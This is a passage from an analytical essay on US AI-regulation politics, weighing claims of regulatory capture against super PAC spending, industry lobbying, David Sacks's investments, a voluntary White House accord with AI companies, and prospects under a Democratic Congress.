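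The charge may also have helped politicians who oppose safety laws in a way the table doesn't show. Many voters distrust large technology companies, and a politician who opposes a safety law can seem to be on the companies' side. If the law would really benefit the companies, opposing it becomes a way to stand up to them. Vance and Schmitt both used the argument this way. Nobody has measured whether it persuaded anyone, and the Senate vote suggests that Blackburn's opposite argument about big technology companies was at least as persuasive in 2025.

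### The super PACs

Both sides have paid to influence elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

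In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The gift was less than a sixth of the sum Leading the Future had reported. Anthropic said it wanted transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and no federal preemption of state laws without a stronger national standard. The export controls could help Anthropic commercially, so the gift is not clear evidence that the company acted without self-interest.

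Brockman's money fits poorly with the usual version of the charge, in which safety laws supposedly protect incumbents such as OpenAI. The RAISE Act imposes its main duties on large frontier developers. If OpenAI's president thought such laws would protect the company from start-ups, he would have little commercial reason to help start-up investors defeat the law's sponsor. He may have thought that the costs outweighed any protection, or simply that the laws were bad.

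The size of the donations is weak evidence of sincerity on either side. If a law would cost a donor's companies $5 billion, spending $50 million against it makes financial sense if it lowers the chance of passage by more than one percentage point. A donor who sincerely believed the law would prevent a disaster, or would hand AI leadership to China, might spend the same amount.

### The reversed charge

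Critics of Andreessen Horowitz say that the companies and investors who oppose regulation are the ones seeking capture, by keeping the government from acting at all. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture corrosive capture. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm's investments could suffer if the Federal Trade Commission protected consumers from fraud. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley's dangerous plan for a second Trump term* argues that the manifesto's promise to free health care, education and housing from captured rules would mean removing protections for workers and the public so that technology companies could enter those sectors.

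David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, made a similar accusation against the leading developers. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that he told a Senate panel in 2024 about a "disconnect" between chief executives who call for regulation and lobbyists who arrive "with the goal of killing or hobbling" bills. On this view, the public warnings make a company look responsible while its lobbying keeps it free of obligations.

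The reversed charge is better documented than the original in one respect, because the companies' letters and lobbying on SB 1047 and the proposed federal ban mostly favoured weaker rules or none. Policy also changed in one case, when the December order gave technology investors much of what they wanted. One of the order's main champions, Sacks, was an investor serving in the White House. Less than two weeks before the order, The New York Times had reported that he still held stakes in hundreds of technology companies, many of them connected to AI. He denied having a conflict of interest.

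But the reversed charge must also meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. It is hard to show that the industry caused the order, because Trump had opposed regulation in many areas where Sacks had no investments.

The two charges can't both explain the same act. If SB 53 was a barrier that protected incumbents, overriding it would hurt them and the December order was an attack on regulatory capture, but if the law was a modest restraint on incumbents, the order was a favour to them. The law's thresholds fit the second description better, although a patchwork of fifty such laws with different definitions could still burden a company that had just grown large enough to be covered.

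### The response to the calls for a slowdown

When the AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, the Los Angeles Times reported. Sacks had called the same request a bid for regulatory capture. The two men named different beneficiaries, and a slowdown that helped China overtake Anthropic would do little to protect the company from competition.

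On 29 September, two weeks after Sacks's post, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord creates no legal barrier to entry, because a company that didn't sign can go on as before. But it resembles R Street's private ordering, with the largest companies policing themselves and paying outsiders to check. It is close to ideal evidence for someone who makes the reversed charge, because the incumbents got public credit for caution without taking on legal duties. The Accord might still do some good. An external auditor could find a problem that a company's own staff had missed, and a company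 would be embarrassed to break a promise it made beside the president.

Anthropic signed, but Amodei soon argued that such promises were inadequate. He wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This suggests that Anthropic was not satisfied with a voluntary arrangement, but a company that wanted the law to bind its rivals would make the same argument.

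Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expected Democrats to regulate more actively than Republicans had. Steven Cohen of Columbia University predicted that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thought some Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. Republicans who don't want to cooperate can use Vance's argument to vote no without claiming that the technology is safe.
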